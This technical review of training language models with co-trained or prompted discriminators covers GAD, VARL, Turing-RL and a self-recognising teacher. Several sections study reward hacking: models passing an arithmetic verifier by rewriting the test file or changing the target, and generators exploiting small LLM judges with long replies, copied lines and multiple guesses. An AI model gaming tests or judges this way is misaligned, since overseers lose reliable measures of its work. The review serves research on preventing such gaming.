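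They tested the method on a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters and a Llama student with 8 billion, using the GPT-5-Chat answers released with GAD. Half of each discriminator batch came from the pool, so the discriminator did no more training than before. They trained each student three times with each method and had three open language models judge the answers on four sets of prompts. Persistent negatives beat ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and judge. These results share prompts and students, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. No people judged the answers, and the tests would not reveal a flaw that all three judges share.

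The discriminator's accuracy was also steadier. It fell below chance once, compared with six times in the ordinary GAD run, and its lowest value was 46 percent rather than 41. These figures come from one run of each method. Each discriminator was also trained against a different student, so the difference could come from how the students changed. When Ma and colleagues gave both final discriminators the same 1,024 answers, the two ranked them similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.80.

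### A discriminator that separates too well

Suppose the teacher ends every answer with an offer of further help and the student never does. A discriminator can then tell the two apart perfectly by checking only for that offer. But this check can't rank the student's eight answers by how closely they resemble the teacher's, and GRPO uses only that ranking.

Cui and colleagues show that the pairwise loss does nothing to prevent this. Suppose a teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers average 0. If both student answers score exactly 0, the average loss is 0.127. If one scores 1 and the other −1, it is 0.181. The loss curves upward, so the higher score raises it more than the lower score reduces it. For a given average score, the loss is therefore lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

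The proof holds the teacher's score and the student's average score fixed, but real training does not. Across many prompts, a discriminator still gains from giving a higher score to whatever the teacher writes more often, and the ideal log-ratio score does separate the student's answers. In a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, the scores collapsed on a minority of prompts. Cui and colleagues compared the spread of scores within each group of eight answers with the spread across all groups. The within-group spread was less than 0.15 times the spread across all groups in about 8.5 percent of groups, and less than a quarter of it in about 15 percent. These shares stayed nearly constant throughout training, so the problem didn't get worse as the discriminator learned. However, GRPO's rescaling gives the affected prompts full-sized updates based on very small score differences.

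Their remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes the eight scores toward the spacing of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1. A second step stretches the larger differences before GRPO computes the advantages. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, the score on LMSYS prompts rose from 48.4 with GAD to 50.2, and the share of answers the judge preferred to the reference rose from 25 to 45 percent. Cui and colleagues report the same trend with a second language-model judge and with human evaluators.

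In theory, when the student matches the teacher, its answers should all score the same, but the extra term still rewards the discriminator for finding differences between them. The term may help most while the student is still far from the teacher, as these small students were.

### Evidence from images and music

Two experiments outside text have also tested co-trained discriminators with people. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained an image-preference model whenever generated images began to outscore reference images. Human raters preferred the resulting pictures to those produced by training with the fixed preference model in 70 percent of comparisons. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody. Twelve experienced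 musicians rated it above an earlier system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

The earlier music system also used less training data, so the musicians' ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect, but a simulated comparison does. Without the discriminator, the model settled into a few safe chords and scored 20.8 on a measure of variety. With it, the model scored 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the human-written accompaniments, and its chords fit the melody slightly better. To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, Wu and colleagues retrained it at fixed intervals for the first 200 updates. After that, they retrained it only when the generator's recent scores were high enough, which happened 27 times in the remaining 800 updates.

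The model's reward also included fixed penalties for silence, repetition, stopping early and breaking the format for writing chords. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties but kept the co-trained discriminator, the model began producing sequences that weren't valid chords. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences stopped this.

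## Restricting what the discriminator sees and when its score counts

Wu and colleagues' music model needed a fixed penalty for invalid chords as well as a discriminator. In July 2026, Damani and colleagues at MIT used a similar combination to set the reward in their method, Verifier-Gated Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL). A verifier determines whether an output receives any reward, and a co-trained discriminator determines how much. The discriminator sees only the properties of the output that the researchers choose in advance.

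### The gated reward

The reward for an output *y* is

*r*(*y*) = *c*(*y*) × D(φ(*y*)),

where *c*(*y*) is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output is reference text. The function φ is the feature map, which reduces the output to the properties the researchers want to match. It can be very simple. In the arithmetic task where a model can cheat, φ removes the model's reasoning and keeps the two files it returns. For stories, φ is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that describes each story under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. Each heading gets at most three sentences, and the discriminator reads only this description.

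Suppose a generator writes four fixes for a faulty program. The table compares VARL's reward with one that adds the two scores instead of multiplying them:

| Fix | D | Multiplied reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, small edit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Correct, complete rewrite | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, small edit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, complete rewrite | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Damani and colleagues' version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages with the multiplied reward are +0.5, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The correct rewrite gets a slightly negative advantage because the group contains a much higher-scoring fix. With the added reward, the advantages are +0.75, +0.15, −0.05 and −0.85. The wrong small edit now gets a much higher advantage than the wrong rewrite, so part of the update trains the model to make wrong answers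 look human. If all four fixes were wrong, the multiplied reward would produce no update, while the added reward would still favor the most human-looking one.

### What the expected reward measures

Write *z* for the description φ(*y*), and π(*z*) and ρ(*z*) for how often the generator and the reference source produce outputs with that description. Leaving the verifier aside for now, the expected reward with an ideal discriminator is

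Σ π(*z*) D∗(*z*) = Σ π(*z*)ρ(*z*) / (π(*z*) + ρ(*z*)).

Since (π + ρ)² − (π − ρ)² = 4πρ, each term equals (π + ρ)/4 − (π − ρ)²/(4(π + ρ)). The probabilities in π and in ρ each add up to 1, so the first parts sum to one half, and the expected reward is

½ − ¼ Σ (π(*z*) − ρ(*z*))² / (π(*z*) + ρ(*z*)).

The sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions of descriptions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap, so the expected reward is one half in the first case and 0 in the second. If people write 60 percent of their stories in the first person, a generator that does so half the time has an expected reward of 0.495, and one that does so 98 percent of the time has 0.391.

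Training doesn't follow the slope of this formula exactly, because each update holds the discriminator fixed. The slope for a description is D∗(*z*)², while the update uses D∗(*z*). Both are higher for descriptions that the generator produces too rarely, so they favor the same changes.

The verifier multiplies the expected reward by the pass rate, and π then describes only the outputs that pass. Damani and colleagues say this makes correctness the primary objective. That is true of any single output, since a wrong one gets no reward, but on average the generator can still trade correctness for resemblance. If it passes 60 percent of the time and its passing outputs match the reference text perfectly, its expected reward is 0.30. It would get the same expected reward by passing 90 percent of the time with a divergence of two-thirds.

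The gate is also why the reward uses the discriminator's probability and not its log-odds. With log-odds, a correct output with a probability of 0.05 would get a reward of −2.9, while a wrong output would still get 0, so the generator could raise its reward by producing wrong outputs. Damani and colleagues also considered two transformations that are always positive. Unlike the probability, which never exceeds 1, these have no upper limit, so a few outputs could dominate an update.

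### Training the discriminator

The discriminator is a language model with an added classification layer. It trains alone for 20 steps before the generator's first update. After that, it trains only on outputs that pass the verifier. Without this filter, it could reach high accuracy by detecting broken outputs, which get no reward anyway, and learn little about how correct outputs differ from the reference text.

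Half of the discriminator's negatives come from the generator's most recent passing outputs, and the other half are a roughly uniform random sample of all passing outputs since training began. Unlike Ma and colleagues' pool, which covers only the last 16 updates, this sample keeps examples of faults that the generator abandoned long ago. But because D∗ now compares the reference text with a mixture of old and new outputs, the formula above holds only approximately.

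A third rule keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong by training it only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80 percent. Otherwise, it stays frozen while the generator catches up. If the generator finds a trick that fools the discriminator, training resumes only once the trick is common enough to lower accuracy below 80 percent. For example, if 10 percent of generated outputs use the trick and the discriminator correctly identifies the rest, its accuracy on generated outputs is still 90 percent.

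Damani and colleagues present these measures as ways to make training more stable, but their ablations test other parts of the method, so we can't tell how much each measure contributes. They also say that instability remains a problem, though they reduced it "through engineering effort". Each of their runs made only one pass through the data with 128 prompts per update, or about 120 to 195 updates. Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator took about 300 steps to fail, so we can learn little from these experiments about longer training.

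### Bug fixing

The bug-fixing data came from RunBugRun, a collection of programming-contest submissions. Each of the 22,000 training examples had a problem statement, a faulty program, unit tests and a fix written by a person. The 500 test examples used different problems.

VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as training on the unit tests alone, while keeping the edits small. The verifier score alone led to rewrites, and the discriminator score alone led to small edits that did not improve accuracy. With 500 test programs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so VARL could be modestly more or less accurate than training on the unit tests alone.

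One published example shows the difference. The faulty program stored the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and used ^ for powers, although ^ means something else in Python. A model fine-tuned only on human fixes corrected the second mistake but kept the first, so its program still crashed. The model trained only on unit tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong. VARL corrected both mistakes and left the rest of the code unchanged.

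In this task, adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's score, which rises smoothly as edits get closer to the original program. Those edits can also be correct, so the generator can earn both rewards at once.

### Stories

Unit tests can't check a story, so an LLM judge, Gemini, replaced the verifier. A generated story passed if Gemini preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. The researchers tested the generator on 200 prompts with a different judge, GPT-5.5. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent.

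At the start, the gate must have blocked most of the training signal. If each story had a 2 percent chance of winning, only about 15 percent of groups of eight would contain a winner, and the other groups would have no effect on training. The win rate may have been higher with Gemini as the judge during training than with GPT-5.5 in the test.

Training on Gemini's preference alone produced a slightly higher win rate than VARL. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the difference may be noise. The stories differed much more. A language model classified each story by 15 features, such as tense, tone, genre and type of ending. Stories from the judge-only model had the least variety in these features and were the furthest from human stories. Many were ominous or overwritten. For a prompt about humans building their own portal to a world of elves, the judge-only model produced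 a story in which the sky turns "an ugly yellow and then black" and the narrator decides that her world is doomed. VARL's story for the same prompt is about a farmer looking for his lost brother.

The discriminator-only model stayed close to human stories in these features but barely raised the win rate. The descriptions included comments on plot holes and originality, so the discriminator had some information about quality. Resembling human stories in such general terms was evidently not enough to make the judge prefer the model's stories.

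VARL's stories are still easy to tell from human ones, at least in principle. Human stories beat them 78 percent of the time, so by the limit for pairs, the total variation distance between the two sources is at least 0.34. The best possible judge could therefore identify the source of a single story at least 67 percent of the time. The 15 test features overlap heavily with what the discriminator's descriptions cover, including tone, plot and wordiness. The test therefore shows that VARL matched people better on roughly the properties it was trained to match, but it does not show whether VARL did so on others.

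No people judged the stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human preferences between pairs of Reddit stories, and the best judge it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73 percent of the time. That figure doesn't carry over directly, because a judge that picked the wrong story at random in 27 percent of comparisons could never produce a win rate as low as 2 percent. Either the comparisons here were easier than those in *LitBench*, or the judge's errors all favored the same side.

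Using a second model for the test helps only if the two judges have different biases. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing, found that the scores of five LLM judges correlated strongly with each other, but two of them correlated very poorly with human scores. GPT-5.5 would probably catch a trick that worked only on Gemini, but would be less likely to catch a style that language models in general overrate.

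### Full stories and summaries

Damani and colleagues repeated the story experiment with a discriminator that read the full text. This discriminator relied on length, which made the generated stories vary widely in length during training. The generator also won less often with the training judge than when the discriminator read summaries.

The swings resemble the cycles that can occur when a discriminator and a generator keep reacting to each other. If human stories are longer than the generator's, the discriminator rewards length until the generator's stories are too long, and then it rewards brevity. A description that leaves out length removes this cue, although the describer's comments on wordiness may still hint at it.

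Work on robots suggests that a discriminator relies more on such shortcuts as training succeeds. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to imitate human operators, using a discriminator that looked at camera images. At first the discriminator could tell robot from human by how well each did the task. As the robot improved, that difference shrank, and the discriminator had to rely more on irrelevant details. With ordinary adversarial training, the robot could lift a block, but it failed when the researchers added two more blocks to the scene.

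Their remedy was to train the discriminator to ignore irrelevant details. They took frames from the beginning of each episode, before either the human or the robot had done anything useful, and penalized the discriminator if it could tell the human's frames from the robot's. A feature map requires someone to list the relevant details. This approach needs no such list, but it does need examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. These would be hard to find for stories, because even the opening sentence is part of the writing being judged.

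### A verifier with a loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the arithmetic task in which a model can cheat. The model must combine a few given numbers, such as 2, 29 and 54, to reach a target, such as 56. The verifier runs the test file that the model returns, so a model can pass by rewriting the test instead of solving the problem.

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, some of which cheated. VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, almost as high as training on the true reward, and ended with a cheating rate of 1 percent. (The abstract that the ICML conference lists for the paper covers bug fixing and stories but not this task, so the researchers may have added it later.)

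Cheating rose briefly around step 30 of the VARL run, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that once the generator cheated often, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign of generated output. The feature map left out the model's reasoning, so the generator could reason at greater length than the demonstrations did. In the example with 2, 29 and 54, it found (54/2) + 29 on its twelfth attempt.

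The final rate of 1 percent is lower than imitation alone would produce. With cheating in 10 percent of the demonstrations and 1 percent of the generator's outputs, an ideal discriminator trained on fresh negatives would give a cheating output a score of about 0.9, which would push the rate back up toward 10 percent. The sample of old negatives may have prevented this, since it still contained outputs from when the generator cheated often. Or training may have ended before the rate could rise again. It lasted only about 120 updates, so VARL wouldn't necessarily settle at 1 percent.

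Damani and colleagues also count only tampering with the test file as cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning, it always cheated by changing the target in the solution file to a number it could reach. Damani and colleagues compute their true reward by running the model's solution file against the original test, so this trick would also pass if that test takes its target from the solution file. Fine-tuning probably made the trick less likely, because a larger model that Khalifa and colleagues had first fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions almost always edited the test instead.

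### Multiplying or adding

How the two rewards were combined mattered a great deal in the arithmetic task, unlike in bug fixing. Cheating always passes the verifier, but the discriminator detects it easily. Suppose a cheating output has a D of 0.02 and an honest but wrong attempt has a D of 0.5. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1.02 and the honest attempt 0.5, so the model does better by cheating on any problem it can't solve. If the rewards are multiplied, cheating earns 0.02 and the honest attempt 0. Cheating still earns more, but the difference is only a fiftieth of the verifier's reward of 1, and it stays small if GRPO's usual division is left out.

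Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found the same pattern when they tried to keep a model's answers short. When they added a bonus for brevity, the model quickly shortened its answers and did worse on the task, whatever weight they gave the bonus. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor avoided this. Their experiments had no discriminator, but they support multiplying rewards whenever the second reward is easy to earn without doing the task.

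Multiplying the verifier's score by the discriminator's helps against cheating only if the discriminator can detect it. A cheating output that passes the verifier still earns the full reward if the discriminator can't distinguish it from an honest solution.

### Why a KL penalty did worse

A simpler way to keep a model's outputs close to its demonstrations is to fine-tune it on them, then train on the verifier's reward with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In the arithmetic task, the cheating rate stayed above 96 percent at every setting, compared with 1 percent with VARL. For stories, a stronger penalty kept more of the human features but reduced the win rate. Even with the strongest penalty, the stories were further from human ones than those produced with VARL.

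Their explanation is that the penalty compares probabilities token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A rewritten test shares most of its tokens with the original, so its penalty can be very small.

The penalties were also weak relative to the reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.01 that factor is e¹⁰⁰, so if the fine-tuned model can't solve a problem and cheats on it 1 percent of the time, the best policy cheats practically every time. At β = 0.3 the factor is only 28, and the best policy cheats 22 percent of the time. But the penalty limits honest solutions too. If the fine-tuned model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and never cheats on it, the best policy at β = 0.3 solves it only 22 percent of the time. A much stronger penalty would probably have reduced cheating in this experiment, but also greatly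 reduced accuracy.

According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the penalty pulls the mix of correct and cheating outputs back toward the starting model's because all passing outputs get the same reward. This helps only if the starting mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce. In one experiment, training was already reducing the share of cheating outputs, and raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 canceled that benefit and cut accuracy from 98 to 82 percent.

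The problem extends beyond KL penalties. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no method using only the prompts, the model's outputs and the verifier's verdicts can guarantee less cheating without also risking correct answers. If two outputs pass and one is wrong, this information doesn't show which, so an update that helps if the first is wrong does harm if the second is. Reducing cheating reliably therefore requires outside information about correctness. VARL gets some from its demonstrations, but only indirectly, by assuming that correct outputs resemble the demonstrations more than cheating outputs do. Moya and colleagues instead propose checking a sample of the accepted outputs and using the results to correct the training updates.

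The arithmetic task has simpler fixes. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the demonstrations before fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning while true accuracy reached about 78 percent. Cleaning the data probably wouldn't have been enough for Damani and colleagues' smaller model, because it learned to cheat without seeing any demonstrations. Another option is to penalize altering the files, since a simple comparison detects tampering. Khalifa and colleagues found that such penalties reduced cheating and let true accuracy keep rising. VARL is therefore most useful for faults that no simple check can detect, but this task doesn't test it on such a fault.

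### What the feature map leaves out

Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features strongly affects what the generator learns to match. The discriminator can't correct differences in anything the features leave out, which for stories includes nearly everything at the level of the sentence. In VARL's story about the farmer, he asks "where was Tarin's belongings" and saws apart a pair of gloves that he later puts on, apparently intact. A three-sentence comment on coherence might mention one such slip, but not all of them. The LLM judge reads the full story, so it provides some protection, but only against flaws that lower its scores.

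The describer is also a language model, and the generator's reward depends on its descriptions. With enough training, a generator could find wording that makes Gemini describe a story as more human than a reader would find it. Damani and colleagues don't report this, but they trained the story generator for fewer than 200 updates, and their feature comparison also relied on a language model to read the stories.

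The researchers have to predict which differences matter and which are shortcuts. Including more features doesn't solve this problem, since the full text contains every feature and the discriminator that read it relied on length. In the arithmetic task, they kept both files and dropped the reasoning. With only the solution file, the discriminator would have had no direct evidence that the generator had rewritten the test.

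## Using a language model as the discriminator

Researchers can give a large language model the full text, rather than a few chosen features like those Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator, and tell it in ordinary words what to look for and what to ignore. These instructions replace training, so the model needs no labeled examples.

A large model can also do things that a small classifier can't. It can read a thousand words of someone's earlier messages before deciding whether that person wrote the next one. It can check the arithmetic in an answer. It can also give reasons for its ratings, which researchers can read to see what the generator is learning to do.

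However, a prompted judge is still a frozen discriminator and has the same weaknesses. It also hasn't seen a large sample of the generator's output, so it has no more basis than a human reader for flagging a feature whose only fault is that the generator overuses it, such as a storm at the end of a story.

### Exploits of a small judge

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write the next line of a conversation. The conversations came from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short dialogues that people wrote to resemble daily life. The same model, given a prompt, acted as the judge. It compared each generated line with the real one and gave up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 point for including the same information. This judge measured similarity, not authorship, but a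 small judge of authorship would probably be just as easy to exploit.

The judge looked adequate before training. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 correlated above 0.5 with human ratings on both measures across 50 samples, and the small judge correlated above 0.5 with Claude across 100 samples. Gandhi and colleagues had also considered rewarding style and intention, but even Claude's correlation with human ratings on those was only about 0.35.

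During training, the score the judge gave the generator rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the generator could write out its reasoning first. But the generator got worse at predicting what people say. Before training, it gave the real next line an average log-probability of −3.56, or about 3 percent per token. After training, this fell to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to −1.72.

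The generator had learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation, ask needless questions and copy recent lines word for word. It also listed several possible replies in parentheses, which probably worked because more guesses made it more likely that one would match what the person actually said. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the generator learned new ones.

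All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. Tricks that a generator learns against a small judge are therefore less effective against a larger one. A generator trained against Claude might still have found tricks that work on it.

Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were real, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. The original model had a win rate of 36.5 percent and the fine-tuned one 47.25 percent. Neither judge-trained model won any comparisons. The highest win rate, 49.75 percent, came from a model trained to give the real replies a high probability, which learned to reason in ways that helped it predict them. With 100 samples, its lead over the fine-tuned model could easily be chance, but the judge-trained models did far too badly for chance to explain.

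### A larger judge with safeguards

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues trained simulated users against a 397-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Their method, Turing-RL, starts with an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on real replies. For each conversation, this model writes four candidate replies. The judge reads the user's earlier messages and the current conversation, then compares each candidate with the user's real reply, with the two shown in random order.

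The judge scores both replies from 0 to 1 on whether they respond to the right part of the conversation, whether their apparent aim fits this user, and whether their style and length fit this user. It then subtracts penalties for copying earlier text, speaking from the wrong person's point of view, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. The difference between the two totals determines the rating, from 1 for the real reply to 7 for the generated one, with 4 meaning the judge can't distinguish them.

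In one training example, a user asked a chatbot where rain comes from, and the chatbot offered to explain the water cycle. The user's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain", while the model wrote "What is the water cycle?" The judge gave the real reply 2.8 points and the generated one 2.0, equivalent to a rating of 3. Its main reason was that the user "consistently types in lowercase" and often leaves out question marks. But five of the user's seven earlier messages began with a capital letter, and six ended with a question mark. The judge picked the right reply for a false reason, and a generator rewarded this way would learn to drop capitals for users who normally use them. Readers can at least see the mistake because the judge had to explain its rating.

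For a rating *s*, the reward is

*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1)/6.

A rating of 3 gives a reward of 0.33, a 4 gives 0.50, and anything from 5 to 7 gives 0.67. The reward is capped because of reward hacking in early runs, so raising a rating from 5 to 7 has no benefit. Raising it from 4 to 5 still increases the reward, so the generator gets a higher reward for a reply that the judge rates as slightly more human than the real one than for a reply that the judge can't distinguish from it.

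The judge's instructions also include very specific warnings about things such as the phrase "But wait", multiple emojis in a short reply, and "'em" in place of "them". The researchers probably added these after the generator used such tricks in earlier runs, though the paper doesn't describe their origin. If so, they were updating the discriminator by hand, one fault at a time.

A separate penalty discourages replies that are much longer or shorter than the real one. On Reddit, a reply between 0.8 and 1.1 times the length of the real one is not penalized. Below that range, the penalty is 0.45 times the relative shortfall, and above it 0.15 times the relative excess, up to a maximum of 0.25. A reply half as long as the real one loses 0.17, about the value of one rating point, and a reply twice as long loses 0.12. The chat setting allows a wider range, from 0.6 to 1.4.

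This penalty blocks the simplest exploit from the DailyDialog experiment, but it is in tension with Wang and colleagues' objection to similarity rewards, because a person who could have replied differently could also have written a longer or shorter reply.

Wang and colleagues evaluated Turing-RL with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated its replies as more human than those of every other model they tested, by a wide margin on chat. But Sonnet used the same three criteria as the training judge, so it could share any blind spot that comes from the instructions. A model can also be useful as a judge without being a good imitator. When they prompted the training judge to play the user, Sonnet rated its replies little better than those of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model because they were long and sounded like an assistant's.

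### The human test

Wang and colleagues also recruited 360 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant read the message histories of ten users. For each user, they saw the real reply and a generated one in random order and chose the one they thought the user had written. Each setting had 100 users, and six people judged each user's pair, giving 600 judgments for every combination of model and setting. Participants had to answer at least 75 percent of the comprehension questions correctly.

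The table shows how often they picked the generated reply, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, Turing-RL's win rate was significantly higher than fine-tuning's (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward's (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it was significantly higher than fine-tuning's (p = 0.0095) but did not differ significantly from the similarity reward's (p = 0.61). A common correction for running four tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the Reddit result against fine-tuning meets it.

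Wang and colleagues treat a higher win rate as better, but a perfect imitator would win exactly half the time. On chat, the two other models were already at that target, and Turing-RL went past it. Its interval, 0.52 to 0.62, excludes 0.50, so its replies probably differ from real ones in some way that makes people more likely to choose them. A reward that is higher for a 5 than for a 4 could have this effect, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On Reddit, the win rate started too low, and both Turing-RL and the similarity reward raised it to one half.

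A rate of one half can also mean the participants found the task too hard. On average, they had to read about 1,300 words per chat user and 1,700 per Reddit user, and they spent longer on the Reddit pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore advise treating the human results as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit.

The results seem to conflict with those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose similarity-trained models never won a comparison. A similarity reward did far better here, so the similarity criterion alone can't explain the earlier failure. The small judge and the lack of a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning are more likely causes. The two papers also report different results for training on the probability of the real reply. This approach did best in the DailyDialog experiment, but when Wang and colleagues tried it, Sonnet rated the results below those of both judge-based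 rewards. However, they tested a different version, which left out the part of the objective that trains the model directly on the real reply because training was more stable without it.

### Are people or language models better judges?

The human results favored Turing-RL less clearly than Sonnet's ratings did, so Wang and colleagues checked whether people were simply worse at the task. For 50 users in each setting, they compared the majority vote of about six participants with Sonnet's choice. A rating below 4 counted as a vote for the real reply and a rating above 4 as a vote for the generated one. They left out ratings of exactly 4.

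Sonnet identified the real reply more often than people did in most of the six conditions. The exception was Turing-RL on chat, where the two were about equally accurate. Both were least accurate on Turing-RL's replies.

With 50 users, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the comparison can show only large differences. It also favors Sonnet, which had detailed instructions about the typical signs of generated text and could in effect abstain by giving a 4, while participants had to choose.

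Even if Sonnet is the better detector, its ratings can't replace a human test of whether people will take the text for human writing. If a model detects flaws that people miss, it will give low scores to text that would fool them. It may also miss flaws that people notice, and give high scores to text that wouldn't fool them.

### A teacher that looks for its own work

Another approach is to ask a model whether it wrote the text. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads a test question and one answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter student. It outputs 1 if it classifies the answer as its own and 0 if it doesn't. The student's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives to 1. The teacher stays frozen, and neither model sees the correct answer during training.

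The probability contains more information than the verdict alone. In a short trial on mathematics and programming, the log-probability raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, the plain probability by 9.0, and the yes-or-no verdict by 7.3.

The fooling rate is the average probability that the teacher classifies the student's answers as its own. The table compares it with the rate for the teacher's own answers and with the student's accuracy on unseen questions. The fooling rates for mathematics and programming come from one run. The other two fooling rates and all the accuracy figures are averages over three runs.

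| Subject | Teacher's own answers | Fooling rate, start to end | Accuracy, start to end | Accuracy with a verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 34.7% | 17.6% to 22.3% | 57.9% to 70.3% | 69.0% |
| School mathematics | 43.1% | 39.3% to 46.0% | 55.7% to 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming | 63.0% | 41.6% to 50.5% | 38.8% to 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 96.3% | 66.0% to 78.0% | 47.9% to 59.8% | 59.0% |

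Accuracy rose by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points respectively, and rose in all twelve runs. The results were close to those from rewarding correct answers directly, although the student never learned which answers were correct.

The fooling rates mean little on their own, because the teacher failed to recognize about two-thirds of its own commonsense answers. GRPO only requires a sensible ranking of the student's answers to the same question, and the teacher could provide that even when its overall rate was very inaccurate.

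### Why fooling the teacher tracked ability

Before training, the teacher was 26 to 41 percentage points more accurate than the student, so a mistake was good evidence that the student had written the answer. In mathematics, the teacher was right 96.3 percent of the time and the student 55.7 percent, which made a wrong answer about 12 times as likely to come from the student. An ideal discriminator that saw only whether an answer was right would score correct answers 0.63 and wrong ones 0.08.

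The teacher never trained on the student's answers, so it couldn't have learned these odds from them. More likely, it judged authorship partly by checking whether the answer was correct. The researchers asked the same teacher about correctness in a separate prompt. Its estimates of authorship and correctness had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.89, depending on the subject, although most of the authorship prompts told it not to judge which response was better in general.

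This is also why freezing the discriminator did less harm here than usual. The frozen teacher checks answers, so it keeps rewarding correct ones even after the student is as accurate as the teacher, whereas a retrained discriminator would stop. Training can therefore push the student past the teacher's accuracy, which is desirable.

The researchers tested the explanation by editing 100 correct answers in each subject. One edit made the answer wrong with as small a change as possible, such as replacing 796 with 797 or turning a plus into a minus. Another only added a label such as "Candidate response" at the top. The table shows how much each edit changed the logarithm of the teacher's probability.

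| Subject | Making the answer wrong | Adding a label |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics | 2.51 | 0.78 |
| Programming | 2.81 | 0.60 |
| Database queries | 4.28 | 0.57 |

A change of 2.51 means the probability typically fell to about a twelfth of its earlier value. The teacher gave the correct version a higher probability than the wrong one in 91.5 to 100 percent of comparisons.

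The effect of correctness is convincing, but the comparison with formatting is weaker, because adding a single line shows little about the effect of a different writing style. In mathematics and commonsense reasoning, the edit changed only the final answer, which then contradicted the reasoning above it, so the teacher may have reacted to the contradiction. For nearly a third of the database queries, no small edit worked, so the researchers made a more conspicuous change, such as making the query return no rows.

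In the training data, which had no artificial edits, the student gave both right and wrong answers to some questions. The right answers had the higher average reward for 71 percent of these questions in commonsense reasoning and up to 90 percent in database queries.

The teacher's score could also give partial credit. When all four programs in a group failed their tests, a verifier would have given no training signal. In 62 percent of pairs from these groups, the teacher gave the higher score to the program that passed more of the individual checks, which is only modestly better than chance. Such groups are common. In the runs with a verifier reward, 74 to 93 percent of groups had four identical scores, compared with about 1 percent for the teacher's score.

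The student did not always get better at the task when it got better at fooling the teacher. Between the first and second pass through the database questions, the teacher's average probability for wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while for correct ones it stayed near 0.95. The student was learning to make its mistakes look more like the teacher's work. With GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, accuracy rose by 13.3, 6.9 and 15.6 points in the three subjects other than mathematics, with one run per subject. Accuracy fell in mathematics, where GPT-5 Mini had accepted most of the student's answers from the start, so the student had little to learn from its verdicts.

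### Order effects and ties

The researchers also tried showing DeepSeek the student's answer beside one of its own and asking which it had written. Depending on the subject, DeepSeek gave the same student answer a probability 54 to 69 points higher when it came first. The researchers concluded that this version could not provide a stable reward, so they did not train with it.

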